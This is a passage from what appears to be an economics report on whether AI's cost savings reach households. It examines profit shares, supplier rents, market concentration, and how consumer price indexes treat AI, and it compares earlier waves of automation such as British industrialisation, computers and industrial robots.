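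The measured profit share also depends on the denominator. Phillips (2026), in *A golden age of corporate profits*, charts after-tax profits as a share of national income, which excludes depreciation. Depreciation is nearly 17 percent of GDP, so profits of 12.2 percent of GDP are almost 15 percent of GDP minus depreciation.

Even the adjusted figure does not measure rent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Corporate Profits* (2026) defines profits as the income from current production that goes to American corporations, including what they earn through foreign subsidiaries. When a German customer pays an American company's German subsidiary for AI software, the American profit share therefore rises at no cost to American households. BEA also deducts the interest that companies pay on debt but not the cost of shareholders' equity.

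That charge can be large. Suppose shareholders' capital in American companies were worth one year's GDP and shareholders could earn 6 percent elsewhere at similar risk. Then 6 of the 12.2 points would be an ordinary return and 6.2 would be economic profit. At 8 percent, economic profit would be 4.2 points. Nobody observes the required return directly, so the level of economic profit is always uncertain.

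Recent changes are easier to interpret. The profit share has risen 1.5 points since the end of 2024. For that rise to be an ordinary return, the required return in this example would have had to go from 6 to 7.5 percent in less than two years, or shareholders' capital would have had to grow by a quarter. Neither seems likely, so some of the increase is probably rent, at least for now. Baker calculates that the increase is worth $3,300 a year per household. AI's contribution could be anywhere between zero and that amount, because profits also rose in industries that have little to do with AI.

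### Where the rents could sit

If owners and suppliers are keeping the gains from AI, the rents could be going to the firms that use it, the companies that supply it, or the makers of scarce inputs such as advanced chips. Profits by industry point toward the suppliers and the makers of inputs. According to Baker, profits rose 303 percent in computers and electronic products and 270 percent in the information industry between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, while GDP rose 53.5 percent before adjusting for inflation. But profits also rose 292 percent in the chemical industry, which is largely drugs, and 590 percent in fossil fuels. In food processing they rose 47.5 percent, slightly less than GDP.

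A supplier with enough market power can base its price on what AI is worth to the customer instead of what it costs to provide. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter, models a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee on each unit of output and an access fee on each firm. Firms adopt AI only if it leaves them no worse off, and the supplier typically raises its fees to that limit.

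In the accounting example, AI replaces staff time worth $20 per tax return, so with no access fee the supplier could charge up to $20. At that price, the practice's cost would stay at $90 and clients would gain nothing. That maximum falls if displaced workers' pay falls, because going back to staff becomes cheaper. If the pay for that work dropped from $30 to $22.50 an hour, the supplier could charge only $15. Clients might then pay $5 less, but the saving would come from the workers' lower pay.

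Adding an access fee lowers the usage fee that firms will accept. In the model, the limit is

largest usage fee = old unit cost × (*F* ÷ (*F* + *A*))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1)) − remaining unit cost

where *F* is a firm's own fixed cost, *A* is the access fee and ε is the elasticity of demand. With the practice's old unit cost of $90, a remaining cost of $70 after AI, and an elasticity of 10, the limit is $20 when there is no access fee. It is about $13 when the access fee equals all of the practice's own fixed costs. A regulator who capped the usage fee at $13 would therefore leave the supplier room to collect a large access fee instead. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators would have to limit both.

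A usage fee harms households by raising each firm's marginal cost, and therefore its price. An access fee instead reduces the number of firms that can cover their costs, so customers have less choice. Access fees are also harder to detect, because the adopting firm's gross profit includes money it must then pay the supplier.

The effect of a monopoly on displaced workers is less clear. Athey and Scott Morton find that workers can lose their jobs to AI while high AI fees keep prices up without bringing the jobs back. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* also finds that a monopoly supplier raises the price of AI and lowers total output, but in its model the workers whom AI can replace earn more than they would if suppliers competed. The results differ mainly because firms in that model replace workers gradually, so a higher AI price protects some jobs, whereas a firm in Athey and Scott Morton's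 model either adopts AI or doesn't, so a slightly higher fee protects none.

Both models assume a single supplier, but American households have found it easy to switch between several. Athey and Scott Morton themselves say that open AI models and competitors that quickly copy the leaders could limit the rents. But AI depends on a chain of chips, AI models, applications and distribution channels such as office software, and a bottleneck at any point can keep final prices high.

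Competition among AI suppliers would not remove the rents of owners of scarce inputs. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a San Francisco Fed working paper, models AI producers that need data and a fixed supply of energy. When AI improves and more firms use it, the price of AI falls but the prices of energy and data rise, so part of the gain goes to the owners of power plants and data.

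### What happens to the firms that use AI

In the San Francisco Fed model, adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and take sales from smaller ones. Later, smaller firms adopt too and win some sales back. Concentration, measured as the share of sales going to the largest tenth of firms, peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. Firooz and his co-authors put American adoption at about 18 percent, based on a Census Bureau survey, and conclude that concentration should now fall. This forecast is fragile because other surveys, which mostly cover larger companies, find adoption rates of 70 percent or more, and fitting the model to a different rate could move the peak.

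In the model by Firooz and his co-authors, larger firms face customers who are less sensitive to price, so they charge higher markups. With the values they chose, a firm of average output charges a markup of 1.16, and one with twice that output charges about 1.20. If AI spreads because it gets better and cheaper, the firms that use it grow and the average markup keeps rising. If it spreads because it becomes easier to adopt, the average markup rises at first and then falls as small firms with low markups gain sales.

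In this model, a subsidy of about 3 percent of AI users' sales raises markups, but it also raises productivity, and on balance households gain the equivalent of 0.35 percent of their consumption. The model has only one household, which receives all the profits, so it cannot show what happens to people who own no shares.

Firooz and colleagues also compared industries, measuring AI use by the share of job postings that list AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, industries where that share grew by one standard deviation more had about 8 percentage points more growth in the top firm's share of sales and 5 percent more growth in markups. From 2019 to 2025, the link with concentration disappeared, but the link with markups remained, at about 4 percent. They interpret this as a sign that cheaper and better AI is driving adoption.

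A simpler explanation for the higher measured markups among AI users is that these firms moved spending from staff to software. Markups were calculated as sales divided by cost of goods sold, which in effect assumes that each industry's output elasticity stayed the same. If a firm with $80 million in cost of goods sold moves $20 million of it from staff to software that is counted elsewhere, this measure rises by a third even though the true markup is unchanged. Sales shares do not have this problem, and they show no link with AI use since 2019. The evidence that AI has raised its users' market power in recent years is therefore weak.

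*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study, finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. However, markups have grown faster at firms that file AI patents, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is a product to sell. The study also finds that large incumbents often buy AI start-ups, which could remove future competitors. These results fit the idea that rents are building up more at AI suppliers than at their customers, but the evidence is correlational, and the findings on adoption do not cover generative AI.

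AI can also raise markups without lowering any costs, by helping firms work out how much each customer will pay. *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses job postings that mention both AI skills and pricing to identify firms that do this. The share of pricing jobs that require AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024 but peaked below 2 percent. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to post such jobs.

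For each additional percentage point by which the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs rose between 2010 and 2023, its markup grew about 0.26 percent more and its sales about 1.1 percent more. The markup result was statistically significant only after Adams and his co-authors controlled for firms' initial size, productivity and research spending. In *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, a summary of the research, Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) say that AI pricing allows firms to become more profitable, which is a stronger claim than these correlations support. The markup was again sales divided by cost of goods sold, so it would also rise at any firm that replaced production staff with software.

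The estimated effect is small. A 0.26 percent higher markup adds 26 cents to the price of a $100 tax return. But no measure of AI's cost savings would include that money, because AI pricing takes it directly from customers.

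## What consumer price indexes record and miss

Economists can observe prices directly, unlike markups, which they have to estimate. Each month, Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) staff collect prices from about 22,000 shops and service businesses and rents from about 6,000 homes in 75 urban areas (BLS, *Consumer Price Index News Release*, 2026). BLS combines these prices and rents into the consumer price index (CPI), which should show any price cuts that AI makes possible. But households can also gain from AI in ways that don't change the index.

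To build the index, BLS sorts what households buy into categories and weights each one by its share of household spending, as measured by a survey. The 2026 weights reflect 2024 spending, so a change in buying habits takes about two years to affect them. In September 2026, shelter, food and energy made up 56 percent of the basket. AI does little of the work of supplying them, so even a large fall in the price of accounting or software barely moves the index.

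Within each category, BLS follows the price of the same item from month to month. Economists call this the matched-model method. If the accounting practice charges $100 for a tax return one year and $82 for the same return the next, BLS records an 18 percent fall. When an item disappears, a BLS employee chooses a replacement. The National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002) cites an estimate that in 1995 about 4 percent of prices each month, or roughly 30 percent over a year, involved a replacement.

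BLS then separates the change in price from the change in quality. Suppose the practice replaces its $100 return with a $110 one that includes year-round advice from an AI tool. If BLS considers the two comparable, it records a 10 percent price increase. For some products it makes a hedonic adjustment, which removes the part of the price difference it attributes to quality, as *Quality Adjustment in the CPI* explains. If BLS valued the advice at $10, it would record no price change. If it had no way to value the advice, it would usually assume the price had changed at the same rate as prices for similar services.

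A new product that doesn't replace one already in the sample enters only when BLS updates the sample. BLS links it in so that adding it doesn't change the index, then counts only later changes in its price. The index therefore misses the benefit of the product's invention and any price cuts before it entered the sample. This is one reason conventional price indexes missed much of the historical fall in the price of light.

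### How the index treats an AI saving

| What happens | What the CPI records | What the household gains |
|---|---|---|
| The practice cuts the price of a return from $100 to $82 | An 18% price cut | $18 |
| The practice still charges $100, but AI finds deductions worth another $50 | No change | $50 in lower taxes |
| A bank replaces its phone agents with a chatbot and keeps its $12 monthly fee | No change | No money, and perhaps better or worse service |
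| A client leaves the $100 practice for a $40 AI tax product | No change | $60 |

When a client switches to a cheaper supplier, BLS does not compare the two suppliers' prices. In effect, it treats the $60 gap between them as a difference in quality. Some of that difference may be real, since an accountant can handle an unusual return that software gets wrong. But if the AI product does the job equally well, the client's cost of living has fallen by $60 and the index does not record the drop.

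The CPI correctly shows no change in the bank's fee, because the customer's money buys no more than before and the bank has kept the saving. But it does not record the change in service. A customer who earns $30 an hour and spends ten extra minutes a month getting past the chatbot loses time worth $5, equivalent to a 42 percent increase in the fee. Another customer may gain by getting an answer at midnight. BLS could adjust the price for these changes only if it had an estimate of what they are worth to customers.

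### Savings that arrive through other firms

Households buy few AI-exposed services directly. Accountants, lawyers, programmers and call centers do much of their work for other firms, and households pay for that work through the prices of things like bread and bus tickets. According to FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026), households spent $79.5 billion on accounting and other business services in 2025. That was less than half a percent of consumer spending.

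Suppose that services like these account for $8 of every $100 that households pay for consumer goods, counting every firm along the supply chain. If AI cuts the cost of the services by 10 percent, the saving is 80 cents. If firms pass on half, the goods cost 40 cents less:

fall in consumer prices = cost share × cost cut × pass-through = 8% × 10% × 50% = 0.4%

The 50 percent pass-through rate applies to the whole supply chain, so it could mean that an accounting practice and the bakery it works for each pass on about 70 percent of their savings.

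If the 0.4 percent fall applied to everything households buy, a household that spends $60,000 a year would save $240. That is worth having, but it would be nearly impossible to detect in the CPI. Spread evenly over five years, the saving would lower inflation by about 0.08 percentage points a year, which is less than the 0.09-point standard error of the 12-month change in the CPI (BLS, *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)*, 2026). Consumer prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to the cost of accounting.

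BLS would also record the saving as cheaper bread, with nothing to connect it to AI. Tracing the saving to AI requires data on what each industry buys from the others, which BEA publishes in its supply and use tables. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) describes how AI software appears in those tables and how hard it is to identify with existing data. Economists therefore often compare industries that use AI heavily with industries that don't.

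### Prices in the most exposed categories

A direct effect should appear first in services that households buy for themselves and that mainly involve handling information. The table shows the main ones. BLS collected no survey prices in October 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding, so it could not publish 12-month changes to October 2026 for most categories. The last column instead compounds the monthly changes from July to October.

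| Category | Share of CPI, September 2026 | Year to July 2026 | July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer software and accessories | 0.030% | +21.2% | −3.3% |
| Financial services | 0.235% | +1.8% | −1.3% |
| Tax preparation and other accounting | Within financial services | +4.1% | −2.8% |
| Bank services | Within financial services | −1.4% | +2.7% |
| Lessons and instruction | 0.156% | +1.3% | +2.0% |
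| Motor vehicle insurance | 2.510% | −4.5% | 0.0% |
| Legal services | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| All items | 100% | +3.4% | +1.4% |

Software, financial services and lessons together make up 0.42 percent of the basket. If the prices of all three fell by 10 percent, the CPI would fall by 0.04 percent.

The tax preparation figures come from a small sample and are very noisy. BLS recorded an 11.8 percent jump in May 2026, and the price then fell in each of the next five months, by 4.5 percent in total. The standard error of the 12-month change is about 3.2 points, so the 4.1 percent increase in the year to July could reflect anything from a fall of 2 percent to a rise of 10 percent. The index could not have reliably shown a saving of 3 or 4 percent that year, even if every American tax preparer had passed it on.

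Motor insurance is by far the largest of these categories, and its price fell. Insurers can use AI to process claims and answer customers, but premiums depend mainly on the cost of accidents and repairs, so the fall is weak evidence of savings from AI.

The data for legal services are worse still. BLS last published a consumer price for them for September 2024. BEA kept using unpublished BLS figures in its own index until it concluded that they were erratic and inconsistent with other sources, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). With those figures, BEA's index showed legal prices rising 6 percent in 2025 and almost 20 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to data from FRED. BEA replaced them with a combination of producer prices for the kinds of legal work that households buy. Producer prices for legal services as a whole had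 been rising even faster than BEA's old measure, according to FXStreet's *New inflation methodology, same-ish result* (2026), an analysis by Wells Fargo economists.

These categories show no clear sign that AI has lowered prices. Prices for software, tax preparation and financial services have fallen slightly since July, but the declines are too brief and noisy to attribute to AI. AI may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how much prices would have risen without it.

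### Software in two indexes

The same software prices have almost no effect on the CPI and a large effect on the PCE price index, which BEA publishes and the Federal Reserve prefers. BEA takes many PCE prices from the CPI and some from producer price indexes, but it weights them mostly by what businesses report selling, while the CPI's weights come from what households report buying.

The two methods give software very different weights. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) reports that software and accessories make up 0.035 percent of the core CPI, which leaves out food and energy, but 1.2 percent of the core PCE index. In the 2024 household survey, the average household spent about $35 on software, apps and portable memory, or roughly $5 billion nationwide. BEA's figure for consumer software was $95 billion in 2017. Households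 forget small purchases, and the figure from businesses may include software that people bought for work, so the true weight probably lies in between.

Software has a tiny weight in the CPI, so the index barely reflects even large changes in software prices. Those prices fell about 5 percent a year for 25 years, then rose about 20 percent in the four months to March 2026. Over the year to May, the PCE measure of software prices rose 14.5 percent, the most since the series began in 1977, and added more than 0.15 percentage points to PCE inflation, according to O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*. The same price increase added about 0.004 points to CPI inflation.

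Part of the jump came from storage media. The CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs as well as software. BEA's software category excludes storage media, but BEA used the CPI's price for it. Barbarino and his co-authors found that the average online price of 20 best-selling flash drives had risen about 70 percent since November 2025 because data centers were buying so much memory. They estimate that storage media caused between a tenth and a quarter of the jump.

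Software price changes are harder to interpret because BLS does not adjust them for quality. The matched-model method once compensated for this, because publishers discounted the old version when they released a new one, and BLS recorded the discount as a price cut. Subscriptions have no old version to discount. If a publisher adds an AI assistant to its spreadsheet program and raises the subscription from $10 to $12, BLS may record a 20 percent price increase even though part of it pays for a better product. Some of the increase may also pay for greater use, because each question to the assistant costs the publisher money.

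To see how much this could matter, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three leading AI models on a range of tests and found an average improvement of 39 percent between November and March. Excluding storage media lowers the software category's annualized price increase from 73 percent to 52 percent. If a quarter of the AI improvement also reached consumer software, the increase would fall to 22 percent, and if half did, to 1 percent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the share assumed to reach consumer software, which nobody has tested. Barbarino and colleagues say the full improvement is probably an upper limit, and test scores in coding or mathematics are a poor guide to what a household would pay for a better spreadsheet.

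A quality adjustment can also hide a real loss. If a household never uses the assistant but can't buy the program without it, the extra $2 a month leaves the household with $24 a year less for everything else. The adjusted index would still show a smaller price increase, or none.

On September 30, 2026, BEA began adding producer prices for games and web hosting to the CPI figure it uses to measure software prices. This corrects the mix of products but not the treatment of AI features. BEA also changed its measures for legal services and investment management. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) called the changes entirely defensible on technical grounds, and the Wells Fargo economists expected them to lower core PCE inflation by about 0.2 points at first. Core PCE inflation was still 3.3 percent in October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation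 hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

BEA's new method for investment management could misstate price changes when AI reduces the hours worked. BEA now estimates the quantity of the service from employment data for the industry, which the Wells Fargo economists describe as total hours worked, and divides spending by that quantity to get the price. Suppose clients pay $100 million a year for a million hours of work. If AI lets the firms manage the same portfolios in 800,000 hours and fees stay the same, BEA would record a 20 percent fall in quantity and a 25 percent rise in price. If the firms instead passed on the saving by cutting their fees 20 percent, BEA would record no change in price. The CPI avoids this problem only because its financial services category covers just bank services and tax preparation.

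### Free AI services

Many households use AI without paying for it. A free chatbot has zero weight in the CPI, so it neither lowers the index nor raises measured real pay, even if it improves greatly over the next year and remains free.

Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik of BEA and Leonard Nakamura of the Philadelphia Fed have estimated what the national accounts would show if they included free content. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* explains that the three treat free content as barter, in which users receive content and give companies something other than money, such as attention to advertising. They leave out free content that comes with a paid product because the accounts already include it.

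| Added growth per year | Up to 1995 | 1995–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.04 points (from 1929) | 0.09 points | 0.22 points |
| Productivity | 0.01 points (from 1948) | 0.08 points | 0.18 points |

Samuels and his co-authors think the acceleration after 2022 is probably due to AI. If AI accounts for all of it, the extra 0.13 points a year add up to about 0.4 percent of GDP over three years. The calculation also covers older kinds of free content, such as advertising-supported media, so AI's share could be smaller. They call their estimates preliminary.

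The barter approach values free content the way GDP values everything else, so it leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis measure that difference by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up a service for a month. In 2025 they estimated that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, based on an average answer of about $98 a month. People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the estimate is probably high. The average is also a poor guide to typical users, because a few people who depend on AI can raise it a lot.

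Even an accurate figure for consumer surplus would measure well-being, not purchasing power. Someone who would want $98 a month to give up a chatbot she uses for recipes and conversation may be much better off for having it, but her wage and rent are the same as before.

Free AI raises a household's purchasing power when it replaces something the household used to buy. Someone who stops paying an accountant $100 to prepare a tax return and uses a free chatbot instead has another $100 to spend. The CPI would not fall, because the accountant still charges $100, but household spending on tax preparation would. There is little sign of such a drop so far, as household spending on accounting and other business services rose 5 percent in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

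## Prices and pay in earlier waves of automation

Price data for AI cover only a few years, too few to show who will benefit from its cost savings. Steam power, computers and industrial robots also lowered costs, and economists have had time to trace what happened to prices, pay and profits afterwards.

### Britain, 1780 to 1900

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that output per British worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich at the expense of wage earners. The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63 percent a year and real wages did not grow. The rate of profit on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth.

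Wages then largely caught up with productivity. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent. By 1900, a British worker produced about 2.8 times as much as in 1780 and could buy about 2.5 times as much.

Allen explains both periods with the same mechanism. New technology raised the demand for machines, factories and other capital faster than the country could build them, so the owners of capital earned high returns. They saved and invested much of that income. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose in line with productivity. This resembles the two cases in the task model, where automation lowers pay if the number of machines is fixed and raises it if machines are plentiful.

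Other historians attribute the wage stagnation to food prices. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. After 1870, cheap American grain increased what wages could buy. Allen suggests that these events may have been incidental, because his model reproduces the stagnation and the recovery without them.

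Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison using newer estimates of British GDP. He kept the wage data behind Allen's work but adjusted them separately for consumer prices and output prices.

| 1780 to 1840 | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% | +38% |
| Pay adjusted for consumer prices | +12% | +21% |
| Pay adjusted for output prices | Not calculated | +44% |
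| Labor share | 55.3% → 49.0% | 56.8% → 59.2% |
| Capital share | 23.3% → 38.5% | 21.8% → 28.3% |
| Land share | 21.4% → 12.5% | 21.4% → 12.5% |

In Crafts's figures, labor's share rose slightly, so prices account for the whole gap between pay and productivity. The things British workers bought rose in price relative to the things Britain made, partly because exports such as cotton cloth were quickly getting cheaper. Foreign buyers of that cloth therefore received some of the savings from mechanization. If the comparison instead begins in 1770, a falling labor share accounts for about a quarter of the gap.

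Allen found that profits rose at the expense of both workers and landowners, while Crafts describes a redistribution from the old rich to the new. Changes in relative prices cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Allen also found that labor's share fell from 50 to 45 percent between 1801 and 1841 in current prices. The GDP estimates matter too. Crafts has the better case on labor's share, because his GDP data are newer and Allen's own later work, which used tables of income by social class, put the share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

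Gregory Clark argues that workers gained more than anyone else. His wage series shows real earnings rising 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, and another, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, shows a 35 percent rise. Allen replies that a milder pause in real wage growth still appears with Clark's price index. He also rejects Clark's estimate of national income in 1801 because it relies on rents for newly let property, which exceeded average rents during wartime inflation. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic wage series, but using them would strengthen his conclusion that labor's share of income held up.

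Even a small rise in real wages was unusual for the time. British population growth rose from about 0.4 percent a year before 1770 to 1.1 percent a year in the following half-century. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries this faster growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. On that view, technology raised pay well above what it would otherwise have been, although pay hardly rose.

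Averages also hide the workers whom machines replaced. Handloom weavers did well at first, because mechanized spinning gave them cheap yarn and plenty of work. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, a fall of 73 percent. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) attributes the collapse to a lack of other work for weavers. It also quotes Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth as saying that, by many estimates, laborers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the higher productivity.

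### Light and nails

British households also gained in ways that price indexes did not record. The economist William Nordhaus reconstructed the cost of lighting back to ancient Babylon. In an interview broadcast by WFDD, he described very modest improvements until about 1800 and far faster ones after that.

A conventional price index misses most of the fall in price when people switch to a new kind of product. Suppose a family spends 10 pence a week on candles, then buys the same amount of light from a new kind of lamp for 2 pence. The price of light has fallen 80 percent, but the index shows no change. The CPI today likewise shows no change when someone replaces a $100 accountant with a $40 tax program.

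Nails are a useful contrast because their form has hardly changed in three centuries. Their price fell by a factor of about 15 relative to overall consumer prices, according to *The Price of Nails since 1700*. A price index can record this kind of fall because the product stays nearly the same from year to year.

Correcting the error would not remove the gap between pay and productivity growth during Engels' pause. An index that overstates the price of light understates both what workers could buy and what the country produced, so pay and productivity would both have grown faster than the figures show.

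### The United States, 1948 to 2001

The usual evidence that innovators keep very little of the value they create is Nordhaus (2004), *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. He counted only profit above a normal, risk-adjusted return on investment, and named it after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who put innovation at the center of economic growth.

In his model, a steady stream of innovations raises productivity at a rate *h* per year, so the cost of a product falls at the same rate. When an innovation arrives, the innovator keeps a fraction *α* of the saving and buyers get the rest. The innovator's share then shrinks at a rate *λ* per year, as patents expire and competitors copy the idea or find something better.

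An innovation made *θ* years ago still earns its owner *α*e^(−*λθ*) of the saving it brought. That saving was *h* times the cost of the product at the time, which was e^(*hθ*) times today's cost. Adding up all past innovations gives the amount by which the price exceeds today's cost:

innovators' margin = *α* × *h* × (sum over all past *θ* of e^(−(*λ* − *h*)*θ*)) = *αh* ÷ (*λ* − *h*)

Nordhaus illustrates this with an *α* of 20 percent, a *λ* of 8 percent a year and productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year. The margin is 0.2 × 0.018 ÷ 0.062, or 5.8 percent. A product that costs $100 to make would sell for $105.80, and its price would keep falling by 1.8 percent a year.

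To estimate *α*, he compared productivity growth in American nonfarm business with capital income as a percentage of total costs. When productivity grew one percentage point faster, that percentage was about 0.4 points higher in annual data and 0.5 points higher in ten-year averages. He set the decay rate *λ* at 20 percent a year, roughly the rate at which patents lose value to their owners. From these figures he estimated that *α* was between 6 and 10 percent, and he settled on 7 percent.

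If the $18 that AI saves on each tax return followed this pattern, the innovator would keep $1.26 of it in the first year, 46 cents after five years and 17 cents after ten, while the full saving continued. If the saving grows with the economy at 3 percent a year and people discount future income at 10 percent, the innovator's share is about 1.8 percent of the total present value. Nordhaus reports 2.2 percent, with a range from 1.3 to 3.3 percent across his estimates.

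The assumed decay rate has little effect on the estimate of innovators' total profits. In one version of the estimate, using a rate of 10 percent instead of 20 gives an *α* of 3.9 percent, and using 40 percent gives 15.7 percent, but profits are between 0.5 and 0.6 percent of output in both cases. The data determine the total, and the assumed rate affects only whether the profits start small and last or start large and fade quickly.

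A bigger weakness of the method is that it detects profits only where margins move with productivity growth. A company that earned the same monopoly profit every year for fifty years would add nothing to the estimate, because the equation's constant term would absorb that profit. When Nordhaus also estimated the decay rate from the data, he got impossible results, such as profits that grew with age. He thinks the business cycle was responsible, since it moves productivity and profits together. The cycle may also have affected the simpler version of the equation.

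An economy-wide average is also a poor guide to any one industry. Drug companies seem to capture a substantial part of the value of new products while their patents last. Farming has had very rapid productivity growth without high profits for farmers or equipment makers. An estimate of 2.2 percent is compatible with both, and AI suppliers could resemble either industry.

Nordhaus concludes that consumers receive most of the benefits of technological change, but his calculation doesn't distinguish lower prices from higher pay. Some of the 98 percent of the benefits that innovators didn't capture could have reached households through their wages. This is plausible because labor's share of income was fairly stable during the period he studied.

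It has been less stable since the data end. After-tax corporate profits have also risen by more than 6 percentage points as a share of GDP since 2000. If innovation caused a tenth of that rise, innovators' profits as a share of output would have more than doubled since Nordhaus measured them. His result is good evidence about the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, but much weaker evidence about the present.

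### Computers, about 1995 to 2004

Economists generally attribute much of the American productivity boom of 1995–2004, when productivity grew nearly 3 percent a year, to computers and software. Wage growth also sped up in the late 1990s. Labor's share of income was still near the top of its postwar range at the start of 2000, so workers were getting a normal share of fast-growing income.

Productivity kept growing quickly after 2000, but the labor share began to fall in 2001 and has not recovered. The technology had not changed suddenly, so something else must have determined who gained. It may have been demand for workers, which was strong in 2000, when unemployment was about 4 percent, and weakened in the recession that followed. Imports and a delayed effect of cheaper computers, two common explanations for the longer fall in labor's share, may also have contributed. The episode shows that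 a computer boom can raise pay quickly, but it provides only about five years of evidence.

Buyers gained from the long fall in software prices, but investors expected companies to keep most of the gains. The stock market value of computer, software and communications companies rose by close to $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus calculates that this rise would have made sense if the companies could keep about 90 percent of the gains from their innovations. If they kept 7 percent, the rise should have been about $410 billion. At the peak in 2000, three industries (computers and electronics, electrical equipment, and information) together lost $8 billion, and they kept losing money over the next two years.

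He expected profits to stay low because new companies could enter easily and because information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once required a staff of scholars and a publishing house, but by 2004 some online encyclopedias were free to read.

Neither reason kept profits low permanently. Since 2019, profits in computers and electronic products and in the information sector have grown several times as fast as GDP. The companies that survived the crash faced fewer rivals than the start-ups of 1999. Losses among AI suppliers during an investment boom are therefore weak evidence that those suppliers will pass on their gains later.

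The formula also suggests that fast-improving industries can have high margins and still pass on nearly all of their productivity gains. Nordhaus used productivity growth of 15 percent a year to illustrate the new economy. At that rate, with an *α* of 7 percent and a *λ* of 20 percent, the margin is 21 percent, compared with about half a percent for the economy as a whole.

If costs fall faster than innovators' profits erode, the margin keeps growing without leveling off. Suppose a product costs $1 to make and sells for $1, and then its cost halves every year. After five years it costs about 3 cents and, by the same equations, sells for about 6 cents. Buyers have received 94 of the 97 cents saved, even though a price of twice the cost looks like clear evidence that the seller kept the gains. From then on, the price falls at roughly the pace of imitation, however fast the cost falls.

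### Industrial robots and prices

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble and move things without an operator. Economists have more detailed data on them than on any other wave of automation, because an industry federation records deliveries by country and industry.

In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth, lowered output prices, and did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of jobs fell.

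An industry may buy robots because it is already growing, which would make robots look more beneficial than they are. To avoid this problem, "Robots at Work" (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) uses the occupations of American workers in 1980, before robots were common, to calculate the share of each industry's hours that robots could later replace. Industries with a high share had more reason to automate, regardless of their sales.

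Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran the analysis and found that much of the result depends on comparing factories with industries that have almost no robots. Robots per million hours worked rose by 1.8 on average in manufacturing and mining, but by only 0.03 in agriculture, construction, education and utilities. Factories differ from schools in many ways besides robots, including how much foreign competition they face. The table shows their estimates for all 14 industries and for the ten that installed robots.

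| Effect of the most robot adoption relative to the least, 1993–2007 | All 14 industries | Ten robot-using industries | Ten industries, more controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | +1.03 (0.39) | +0.52 (0.32) | +0.61 (0.29) |
| Total factor productivity | +0.76 (0.33) | +0.65 (0.25) | +0.72 (0.23) |
| Output prices | −0.73 (0.36) | −0.42 (0.34) | −0.50 (0.30) |
| Wages | +0.08 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.05 (0.01) |

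The figures are changes in logarithms, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column controls for import competition and the age and sex of the workforce. A price effect of −0.73 means prices ended up about 52 percent lower in the industry that adopted robots most than in the one that adopted them least, and an effect of −0.50 means they ended up 39 percent lower.

If the prices of labor and other inputs do not change, total factor productivity growth lowers the cost per unit of output by about the same percentage. Dividing the price effect by the productivity effect therefore gives a rough pass-through rate, which is 96 percent across all industries but only 64 to 69 percent in the ten that used robots. The price estimates for those ten industries are not statistically significant, so the true rate could be anything from zero to more than 100 percent. Bekhtiar and colleagues consider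 their result consistent with one study finding that firms may not pass on all of their gains from automation and another finding that firms using robots had higher markups. Automation itself can inflate measured markups, so the price evidence is more informative than the markup evidence.

Whichever version is right, wages in the industries that adopted robots barely changed. The largest estimate, +0.08, is about a tenth of the corresponding effect on productivity. This fits the pattern in American manufacturing, where employers pay roughly what their workers could earn elsewhere. Any gains to workers would therefore have to be found outside the industries that adopted robots.

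### Robots and local jobs

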